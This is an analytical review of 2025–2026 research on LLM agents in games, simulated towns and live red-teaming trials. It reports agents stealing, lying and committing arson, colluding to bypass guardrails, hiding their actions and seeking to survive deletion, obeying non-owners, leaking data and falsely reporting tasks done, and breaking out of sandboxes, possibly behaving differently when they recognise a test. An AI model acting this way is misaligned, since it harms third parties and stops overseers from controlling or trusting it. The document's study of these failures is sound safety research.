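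It is less clear that reasoning itself was the cause, since o1 and o3-mini also differ from the other models in their training. The cleanest comparison in the table is between the three o3-mini rows, which show the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Contributions rose with more reasoning, while the share of free riders fell and then rose. This evidence is weak because the high setting was run only once due to its cost, but it doesn't support a simple rule that models become more selfish the longer they reason.

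The study doesn't cleanly compare strong and weak models either. The worst free rider, o1-mini, was a small-tier model, and GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more than the larger GPT-4o.

The reasoning models didn't earn more by free-riding. The o1-mini agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o. If nobody had contributed or punished anyone, each agent would have earned 40. The o1-mini agents chose what earns the most in a single round but didn't find a strategy that worked well over fifteen.

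### Recent models defect with or without reasoning

By 2026, the difference between reasoning and other models had largely disappeared, at least in games that last one round. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In their version of that game, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. A player therefore earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does.

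The five newer models nearly always defected in all four games. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and a small Qwen model that doesn't reason at length. The much older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

GPT-4o sometimes identified defecting as the better move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation doesn't seem to have come from goodwill. A count of cooperative moves would make GPT-4o look like the safest of the six models, partly because it was the worst at the game.

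Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that cooperating could be in a player's own interest. In one version, the same players met repeatedly. In another, they could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else had also used the mediator. In a third, they could sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did.

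On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in the original games. Repetition raised the average to 0.59, the mediator to 0.70 and contracts to 0.80. Showing players the past behaviour of a new partner helped much less, with averages of 0.23 to 0.32.

The stronger models did best under the mediator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, while the small Qwen model scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.24. These scores measure a model's own earnings, not how often it cooperated, but they suggest that stronger models defect when that earns them more and are good at cooperating when the rules reward it. An operator who can change the rules may therefore gain more from doing so than from looking for a more cooperative model.

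Strong models can fail even without any temptation to defect. In a stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, and the only risk in cooperating is that the other player won't. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o both regularly failed to reach mutual cooperation.

### When the user asks for selfishness

Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked models for "collective" strategies in some cases and "exploitative" ones in others. The models described their strategies in words and then turned them into code, so hundreds of agents could play without calling the model for each move.

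Willis and colleagues write in the abstract of the February 2026 version that newer models tend to produce worse results for society than older ones when agents put individual gain first. They have since revised the paper to cover three small-tier models, and the new abstract doesn't include this claim.

The February results gave it only limited support. That version compared six models, and the three newest commercial ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, were all small-tier, so the comparison provides little evidence about the strongest models available.

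Groups of Haiku 4.5 strategies written to exploit others earned the lowest possible payoff in the public goods game, because they all defected. In a shared-resource game, all three commercial models did almost as badly as possible unless most of the strategies were collective. Llama 3.1 70B and the older Mistral 7B did better without such a majority.

Mistral 7B wrote much the same strategies whether the researchers asked for exploitative or collective ones. It looked less harmful because it largely ignored the request to be exploitative. Haiku 4.5 followed both requests closely, and it was the only model whose collective strategies got the best possible result from the shared resource at every group size. The researchers left out the strategies that Mistral and Llama failed to turn into working code, which probably made the remaining ones simpler.

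Haiku 4.5 was among the safest models in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. Its results here are consistent with that, because the user had asked for the exploitation and no rule of the game forbade it. But they show that a low unsafe rate in an office scenario is a poor guide to how a model will behave when its user wants to win.

### When breaking the rules pays

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gives the prisoner's dilemma an ethical side, which a game about points doesn't obviously have. In one scenario, two competing AI companies decide each month whether to train on data that violates their users' privacy. If only one does, it wins 75% of the new users. If both do, watchdogs notice and fewer people sign up with either. In other scenarios, players decide whether to report earnings honestly to a business partner, as a contract requires, or whether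 to pay more for a production process that doesn't harm the environment.

Nine models played these scenarios as prisoner's dilemmas and as public goods games, mostly against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. As in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the researchers gave the agents no explicit goal. An agent's score is the share of rounds in which it took the ethical option in the prisoner's dilemmas, or the share of its money it contributed in the public goods games.

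GPT-4o-mini had the highest score (76%), followed by GPT-4o (68%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56%), Llama 3.3 70B (49%), o3-mini (47%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (30%), DeepSeek-V3 (23%), DeepSeek-R1 (15%) and Qwen3-235B (8%). More capable models were not generally more ethical. Less capable models tended to score slightly higher, but nine models from six developers can't establish a trend, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than several weaker models.

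The ethical framing made all nine models cooperate more than they did in a neutral version of the same games, and it raised GPT-4o's score from 20% to 68%. But every model behaved less ethically when a low payoff could end its game early. Every model also did worse in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, partly because the public goods game gives partial credit, so a company that pays half of what it should gets half marks.

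Models also lost marks for retaliating, which was scored as a moral failure even against the half of the fixed opponents that always defected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most likely to copy its opponent's last move, which may have lowered its score. Whether the penalty is fair depends on the scenario. Many people would accept that a company can stop sharing its earnings with a partner that has broken their contract, but a competitor's misuse of data doesn't excuse a company for violating its own users' privacy.

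### Why the results split

The most likely explanation is that the games test different abilities. To preserve the stock in a shared lake, an agent has to work out how the stock will grow, predict how much the others will take and persuade them to take less. To free-ride, it only has to notice that contributing costs more than it returns. A weak model may fail to preserve the stock because it can't plan, but contribute to a common fund because it doesn't notice, or doesn't act on, the chance to gain by keeping its money.

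Several models appear in more than one study, so we can check this. For Llama, the table's lake column shows Llama 3 and the other columns show the later Llama 3.3.

| Model | Lake | Public goods contribution (of 20) | Ethical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Collapsed in month 1 | 14.9 | 76% |
| Llama 70B | Collapsed in month 2 | 18.7 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | Lasted 12 months | 13.7 | 68% |
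| DeepSeek-V3 | Lasted 12 months | 14.3 | 23% |

GPT-4o-mini fits the explanation well. It destroyed the lake, which badly hurt its own results, but it never free-rode in the public goods game and made more ethical choices than any other model, so it is hard to call it either selfish or cooperative. DeepSeek-V3 managed the lake almost perfectly but usually took the profitable option when the ethical one cost it money.

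GPT-4o did fairly well on all three, so a model that can plan doesn't have to be selfish. Training could explain this, as it explains much of the variation in refusals of harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3's cooperation also varied widely between games. It never free-rode in a group of seven that could reward and punish its members, but it cooperated in only 6% of cases in the neutral versions of the two-player games.

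If planning is what matters, selfishness might not keep increasing with capability. A model that considers only the immediate gain will free-ride, while a better planner may take other players' responses into account and contribute for a larger long-term gain. The results with repeated games and mediators in *CoopEval* suggest this. However, they don't suggest that a stronger model would give up anything in a one-off game with a stranger and no contract.

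### When learning and variety cause overload

More sophisticated agents can also do worse without any selfish intent, because they act at the same time. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents that share a resource with a fixed number of places, such as seven electric cars sharing two chargers. Each round, every agent decides whether to try for a place. If too many try, the system overloads and the agents that held back win the round. If there is room for all that try, those agents win.

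The agents used very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, to predict demand from recent rounds. The "intelligence" in the title doesn't mean a larger model. Johnson varied whether the agents were identical or used a mixture of different models, and whether they had fixed habits or learned from their wins and losses. Some agents could also form groups with others that behaved like them.

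Variety and learning made overload more common when there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, but reduced it to almost nothing when there were places for more than about 60%. This is because agents that learn tend to split into opposing blocs, typically two blocs of three and one agent on its own. A bloc of three that moves together will overload two chargers but fits easily into five. Johnson therefore recommends cheap, identical software for seven cars that share two chargers, and varied agents that learn if they share five.

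When there was only one place, the most sophisticated group overloaded it in about 92% of rounds. The simplest group would overload it in about 26%, but that figure comes from a formula in which each agent tries for a place with a probability of one in seven. The formula makes average demand exactly one agent, which matches the one place available. Demand from a real group of simple agents might not match it so well.

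Johnson adds that Mori and colleagues ran this game with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that larger, more capable models did worse, but Johnson gives no figures. The condition about scarcity is better supported than any general claim about model size.

### When defection is a safety failure

A model that defects isn't necessarily unsafe. *CoopEval* asked models to score as many points as possible, and in a single round they do that by defecting. A letting agency could reasonably complain if its AI agent kept paying for a service that competitors used for free.

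Cooperation can also be the harmful choice, as in price-fixing. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, and if they are guilty, the public is better off when they betray each other. A game's score usually covers only the players, so it can't show whether anyone else gained or lost.

Defection is most clearly a safety failure when an agent breaks an agreement or a law, or harms people outside the game. By that standard, the scenarios of Backmann and colleagues are the most relevant. Most models behaved best when the victim would be their own business partner and worst when it would be users whose privacy they could violate. The researchers suggest this is because the agents were partners in the first scenario and competitors in the second. Whatever the cause, the result is worrying because the users had no part in the game and no way to respond.

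The other games involve different kinds of failure. Emptying a lake of fish that would have fed the agent for a year is closest to operational failure, because the agent meant no harm but made a serious mistake. Writing an exploitative strategy at a user's request is closer to misuse if the strategy hurts someone, and may be ordinary competition if it doesn't.

### Harm in working groups and larger populations

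Agents in real jobs usually face situations more complex than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful group behaviour in simulated work, such as setting prices, sharing computers and passing a task from one agent to the next. They defined 15 risks, built a simulation for each and ran every condition several times. They report that harmful group behaviour arose frequently and under a wide range of conditions.

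Agents acting as sellers, for example, gradually came to keep prices high, though they had no explicit way to agree on them. Agents that shared a cheap but limited supply of computing time could pay to move up the queue, and some used this to keep the cheap supply to themselves. Warning the agents against unfair behavior often didn't help when such behavior still benefited them and nothing in the system prevented it. This matches *CoopEval*, where changing the rules had large effects.

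Some of the failures involved no selfishness. In group discussions, the majority view tended to win even when an agent with expert knowledge disagreed with it and the moderator had initially opposed it. Agents with fixed roles did worst when their instructions were moderately unclear. They followed clear instructions and adapted to very vague ones, but moderately unclear ones led them to adapt in ways that clashed with their roles.

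Huang and colleagues warn that greater capability can worsen both exploitation and overconfident agreement. That is plausible, but their experiments mainly vary how agents interact, such as who can talk to whom and what each stands to gain, so they are better evidence about those conditions than about stronger and weaker models.

Larger groups seem to make cooperation harder. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could each choose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy whoever was earning most. They measured the share of the possible benefit to society that the population achieved by the end. When agents played in groups of 64 instead of 4, this share fell from 20% to 12% in a public goods game and from 73% to 5% in a shared-resource game. In a game where at least half of the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, it fell from 52% to 20%.

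In the public goods game, the drop was partly due to the payoffs. The multiplier was 2, so an agent got back half of each unit it contributed in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 of a unit in a group of 64. In the shared-resource game, a group of 4 could by chance contain only cooperative agents, which then earned more than everyone else and attracted imitators. Cooperative strategies won all 100 simulations with groups of 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written most of the winners. With groups of 64, exploitative strategies won every time, and Haiku 4.5 had written 98 of the 100 winners.

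In the disaster game, GPT-5 mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its strategies relied on the other players following a rota they didn't know about. For example, even-numbered players were supposed to contribute in even-numbered rounds. The instructions had ruled out such schedules because the players couldn't communicate. When the others didn't follow the rota, these strategies typically punished them by refusing to contribute.

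## Long-running simulated societies and live trials

Agents doing real work may run for weeks, with many tools and no natural end to the job, while a game gives its players a few fixed moves and ends after a set number of rounds. To get closer to real working conditions, researchers have left agents in a simulated town for days and invited people to attack agents that have real email accounts and computers.

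### Five copies of one town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town that their employer, the AI company Emergence AI, built to study agents over long periods. Ten agents live there for 15 days, with New York's real weather and live news. The researchers ran five copies of the town. Four each used a single model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed the four models. The agents' roles, rules and starting resources were the same in all five.

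The agents act only through tools, of which there are more than 120, from casting a vote to writing a blog post. Some tools work only in one place, such as the town hall. Every agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents regularly present their achievements to one another and vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also ask others for credits or steal them. Agents can also vote to remove one another from the town, and Emergence AI's own post about the study, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, describes one agent that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

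The researchers counted a crime only when an agent succeeded in punching another agent, stealing its credits or setting fire to a building. The agents' instructions called all three acts illegal or criminal, but they also gave agents reasons to commit them. Each agent had an influence score to keep up, and the prompt listed punching among the ways to raise it, just before warning that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator agent had orders to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations. The crime counts therefore partly measure how models handle conflicting instructions, and a town with less provocative prompts would probably have had much less crime.

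The table gives the totals from Emergence AI. The last column is each total divided by the number of agents (ten) and by the number of days the world lasted.

| World | Crimes | Days it lasted | Agents alive at the end | Crimes per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 15 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | About 4 | 0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | Up to 7 | 0 | 0.03 |
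| Mixed | 352 | 15 | 3 | 2.3 |

The Gemini world had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok world because it lasted nearly four times as long. The crime rates were almost identical (683/150 and 183/40).

Even these rates assume that all ten agents lived until their world ended, so they are too low for any world where agents died early. If the Grok agents died at a steady pace over the four days, they lived for two days on average, and the true rate was about 9 crimes per agent per day. Per action, however, the Gemini world had a slightly higher rate than the Grok world. Akkil and colleagues report that 5.3% of actions in the Gemini world broke the rules, compared with 4.6% in the Grok world.

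An average over a whole run also hides changes during the run. The researchers had a language model label every action in all five worlds as a violation or not. Its counts are too high because they include failed attempts and mentions of past crimes, but they are available for each day. By the fifth date in the log, the labelling model had flagged 399 violations in the Grok world and 167 in the Gemini world. The Gemini world's rate then rose from about 33 flagged violations a day to about 71. A four-day test would have made Grok look much more dangerous than Gemini, but the totals after 15 days suggest the opposite.

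GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, almost as few as Claude's, but the low count is misleading because they all died. According to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They cast no votes, and fewer than a quarter of the town's buildings were visited by three or more of them. This is an extreme case of agents failing before they can do harm. In a real job, letting the whole operation run down would itself be a serious failure.

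### What the Claude world's zero leaves out

In the Claude world, all ten agents survived, none committed a crime, and together they added 32 articles to the town's constitution. But they may have been too agreeable, since 98% of their votes on 58 proposals were in favour.

Agents in the Claude world also told the most confirmed lies. In these cases, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, although the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 of these false pleas in the Claude world, 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world, 3 in the Gemini world and none in the GPT-5-mini world.

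Here too, the difference is smaller per agent per day than in the totals, with 0.12 confirmed false pleas in the Claude world and 0.10 in the Grok world. A plea that one agent sent to five others counted as five, and all 29 statements flagged as deceptive in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched for the lies and may have missed more of them in the town run by a closely related model. The figures show that an agent can commit none of the listed crimes and still deceive others for its own gain, but they can't establish that Claude agents were the most dishonest.

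Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in 15 days in the simulated town, but it behaved much worse in Anthropic's experiment, where three agents had conflicting orders for the same software. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst. One likely reason for the difference is that the town's agents could all succeed at their different jobs, while only one of the three programmers could succeed.

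### One Claude agent in the mixed town

In the mixed world, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Emergence AI writes that Claude agents there "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The evidence for this is a single episode. Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had twice burned down the home of Kade, one of the two Claude agents. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were the only 3 violations in the two Claude agents' 8,168 actions.

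Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. At its mixed-world rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions, it would have committed about 1.3 there on average, with roughly a one in four chance of committing none. Kade's record alone therefore can't show that the mixed world changed its behaviour. The other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no crimes, which strengthens the contrast somewhat, but Kade's three offences came in one burst, so they are closer to one event than to three independent ones.

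Even if the change was real, it may not have been learning, because an agent that retaliates after repeated arson may have had that tendency all along. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world, so the researchers never saw how Kade would respond to arson there.

Grok's results are better evidence that the group affects a model's behavior, and the effect is reassuring. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke the rules.

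| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The three Grok agents broke the rules 10 times in 2,277 actions in the mixed world. At the rate of the Grok-only world, they would have broken them about 105 times. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding majority restrained them. Having fewer partners to fight with may also have reduced their violations. In the Grok-only world, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back within the same minute, and threats and theft followed within 90 minutes. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent had that victim's role. Experiments that swap a single agent and keep everything else fixed separate these explanations better.

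The figures for individual models in the mixed world also depend on very few agents. Flora and one other Gemini agent committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third Gemini agent committed 3, even though it was the conflict mediator. Whether an agent ran on Gemini was therefore a poor guide to whether it would commit 3 violations or more than 100.

The total for the mixed world is uncertain. Emergence AI's post gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, which would lower the rate from 2.3 to 1.6 crimes per agent per day. Different definitions of a crime may explain some of the gap. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the project's page for sharing code and data, includes intimidation in the crime measure, while the paper's definition leaves it out. But the paper also gives two different counts of Flora's arsons, 28 and 56.

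Emergence AI writes that crime in the mixed world levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that most of the possible offenders were dead, and the three survivors seem to have included both Claude agents.

### Do the towns show that weaker models are less safe?

The results are consistent with weaker models being less safe, but they are poor evidence for it. Three of the four models were small-tier, and all three did badly in some way. The exception, Sonnet 4.6, was Anthropic's mid-tier model. Akkil and colleagues describe the four models as matched by cost tier, but Anthropic's small-tier model at the time was Haiku 4.5.

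Each model also came from a different developer, so any difference between models could come from their tier or from how their developers train them. The three small-tier models behaved very differently from one another. Gemini 3 Flash's agents committed crimes constantly and all survived, while GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes and died. Grok's agents had a high crime rate and died early. The researchers ran the Grok-only world with a version of the model that doesn't reason before it answers, which may have made its agents more impulsive.

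A town of ten Haiku 4.5 agents would be a useful addition. In the office scenarios of *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as Sonnet 4.6. A similar result in the town would suggest that a model's developer matters more to safety than its tier.

Chance is harder to rule out than it might seem from the large totals. The researchers ran each version of the town several times and found the same overall pattern, but the numbers varied, and the published figures come from one representative run of each. They explicitly decline to rank the models on that basis. Each world also counts as roughly one observation, as each simulated party did, because agents running on the same model often make similar choices. If one agent responds to an insult with arson, several others may well do the same. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave their branch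 of a software project exactly the same name.

### Agents that collude

Emergence AI has since run a second season. According to the project's page, it planned to use Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, and to run another mixed world. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with the company's founder, describes the season as under way in July.

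The company published results in September. Angelo (2026), *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that the company ran eight simulations of leading models facing cybersecurity threats, and that agents could easily team up to get around the limits placed on them. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news brief based on Bloomberg's reporting, instead reports seven identical worlds over 16 days.

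This time the researchers introduced shocks, such as phishing attacks and false information. According to 华尔街见闻, the agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide their actions and developed a language that human observers struggled to understand. In one scenario, they voted to "kill" another agent based on claims none of them had checked. When they thought people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

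These behaviours are worrying, and the models are probably stronger than those of the first season, but this doesn't show that stronger models collude more. The brief gives no rates for individual models. The two seasons together could in principle allow a comparison that the first did not, between a weaker and a stronger model from the same developer in the same town. But the second season also added attacks designed to cause trouble, so a rise in bad behaviour could come from the attacks as easily as from the models.

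Anthropic has tested more directly whether stronger models are better at judging what other agents tell them. In one experiment, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could catch it only by noticing that its reports contradicted the others'. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%.

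Another experiment gave four agents different pieces of evidence about a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact favouring the right one was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, so the weaker groups failed at sharing and weighing evidence. In a simulated town, such agents could easily convict someone on the basis of a rumour. However, both experiments measured accuracy, and agents that judge evidence accurately may still be willing to collude.

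### Attacking agents in the real world

The agents in these towns could burn buildings but couldn't damage anything that belonged to a real person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) studied six agents that could. The researchers set them up with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and a computer. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and an owner who gave it instructions. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

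Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and eleven case studies describe their successes. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, used computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

In one case, a small request led to real damage. A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and it agreed. After it revealed that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm and went ahead when she did. The agent lost access to the email setup its owner had chosen, and it didn't properly check whether the secret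 was gone.

This was an operational failure by a model the researchers had chosen for its strong performance. The agent rightly asked for confirmation, but from somebody who had no authority over the account. At the letting agency, the equivalent would be checking a change of bank details with the person who requested it.

### Why case studies can't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of chances to fail, but a case study only describes a failure. Case studies of eleven serious failures could read the same whether there were 50 attempts (a rate of 22%) or 2,000 (about 0.6%).

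The researchers also chose their own attacks, dropping some approaches and pursuing others, as a real attacker would. Attackers return to weaknesses they find, so even a full count of attempts wouldn't show how often the agents fail with ordinary users. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and they say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates.

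The setup made failures easier to find. The agents could run any command on their machines and change their own instructions. The researchers also let many people talk to them, although OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's channels. An agent with fewer permissions might have made the same mistakes but done less damage.

The trial also does not compare a strong model with a weak one. The researchers picked both models because they were good at coding and agent tasks. The Kimi and Claude agents were on different Discord servers with different owners, so each model's failure count would depend partly on who attacked which agent and how hard they tried. A tester could get a proper comparison by turning the email case into a scenario and running it 100 times with each model.

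Incidents outside planned trials have the same limits. Anderson's review covers three, including the spying campaign that used Claude sub-agents. In another, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They left messages for one another in file names and shared attack methods. After OpenAI unknowingly wiped their first message board, they built another. In the third, the attack by Mythos 5 during AISI's testing, copies of the model also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

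All three incidents involved frontier models, but this is weak evidence that frontier models are less safe. A weak model is unlikely to break into a well-defended company, however willing it is to try, so it will rarely appear in a list of successful break-ins. Smaller failures by cheap agents, such as sending a few hundred pounds to the wrong tenant, will probably never make the news. Developers also concentrate their most demanding security tests on their strongest models. In the OpenAI case, the company had deliberately switched off its monitoring and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

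It is also unclear from the incidents how much the agents influenced one another. One OpenAI agent gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue the attack. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents that would have misbehaved anyway. OpenAI believes that training models to work as sub-agents made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, a small-tier model with the same training might be just as willing, but nobody has reported an incident that would test this.

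Incident reports would be more useful for comparing models if developers also published how many agents of each model were running, for how long and with what access. Researchers could then divide each model's failures by the total time its agents ran, as they can for the simulated towns.

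## Are weaker models a separate class of risk?

The worst incidents of 2026 involved some of the strongest models available, yet many office tests found that weaker models failed more often. We could reconcile these facts by treating weaker models as a separate class of risk, with its own causes and rules, or as one end of a scale that includes every model.

Weaker models count as a separate class of risk only if they meet at least one of four conditions. The first is that they fail in ways that stronger models don't. The second is that their failure rate jumps once capability falls below some level, rather than rising gradually. The third is that weakness itself causes their failures, rather than something that often goes with it, such as poor safety training. The fourth is that they need safeguards that stronger models can do without.

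### Do weaker models fail in different ways?

The best evidence that weaker models fail in a distinct way comes from delegated work, where Haiku 4.5 often left signs of forgery out of its reports to Opus 5. This is especially dangerous because the agent acting on the report can't see what was left out.

But stronger models also draw careless conclusions from documents. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided that the software maintainer it was attacking was an AI agent, because the maintainer's files included instructions for Claude. A human programmer who used Claude as an assistant would have the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested.

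Weak and strong models differ in how often they make each type of mistake relative to others. In *GuardianAgentBench*, for example, the balance between wrong and missing tool calls differed between the two groups. But both groups made both mistakes, so the difference is one of degree.

### Is there a break in the rates?

In the test with decoy tools, two models with 8 billion parameters fell for one type of decoy at least 25% of the time, while the commercially hosted models almost never did. The test included no models of intermediate strength, so it can't show whether the rate drops suddenly or gradually as models get stronger.

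Wang and Mannby tested a wider range of models, 13 in all. Each model read a short passage and answered a question about it. They then took the passage away, and another agent, posing as an expert, argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often each model changed a correct answer to the wrong one.

| Model | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2% |
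| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |

The clear gap between 12% and 46% mostly separates OpenAI's newer models and the larger Claude models from the rest, rather than strong models from weak ones. GPT-5-nano, a very small model, is below the gap, and Mistral's large model is above it. The highest figures also overstate the effect of the argument, because some models changed their answers even when they weren't given one. Llama 3.1 8B did so 58% of the time.

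When the passage stayed in view, 12 of the 13 models never changed a correct answer, even when the false expert cited a source. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its correct answer half the time. Models may therefore need a minimum level of ability to use the evidence in front of them reliably, but even Llama 3.1 8B met it on these short passages.

### Does weakness itself cause the failures?

In the fishing game, several models stopped emptying the lake of fish once the prompt gave them the safe catch limit, probably because they hadn't been able to work it out themselves.

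Refusing harmful work is different, because a model may recognise the danger when asked and still carry on. Before each harmful task, Ma and colleagues asked the models whether it might cause harm, and the models rated the probability above 99%. One of them, Qwen3-32B, then refused only 16% of the tasks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the question itself suggests that the task could be harmful, and Ma and colleagues report the answers only for harmful tasks.

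Mythos 5 had the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the point at which it was about to attack the maintainer. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

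When Ma and colleagues supplied the right tool for each step, all eight models refused more harmful tasks, which they take as evidence that planning interferes with safety in models generally. Weaker models could still be a separate class of risk if planning leaves them with less capacity to think about safety, but the small models didn't show the biggest increases. Refusals rose from 27% to 70% for the large Qwen3 reasoning model and from 39% to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% to 40% for Qwen3-32B and 58% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The list of tools may also have increased refusals by making a task's purpose more obvious.

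### Two versions of Mythos

The clearest evidence that something other than capability can determine a failure rate comes from two very strong models, Claude Mythos 5 and the later Mythos 5.2. Anthropic ran both in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment that should keep an agent from reaching anything outside). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

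The rate of sandbox-breaking fell by more than 90% as capability rose, so lower capability doesn't explain why Mythos 5.2 was safer. The testing organisation METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had found to be at least as good as Mythos 5 at cybersecurity.

Better safety training is the obvious explanation, but the newer model may also have noticed that it was in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models attacked the maintainer far less often. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI couldn't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test.

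Suppose that Mythos 5.2 broke out of the sandbox as often as Mythos 5 when it believed the situation was real, and never when it suspected a test. It would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios for suspicion alone to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. That is conceivable, since AISI found that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But a model may consider that possibility without acting on it. In the audit figures that cheema discusses, awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. If it prevented breakouts in the same share of sandbox scenarios, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%.

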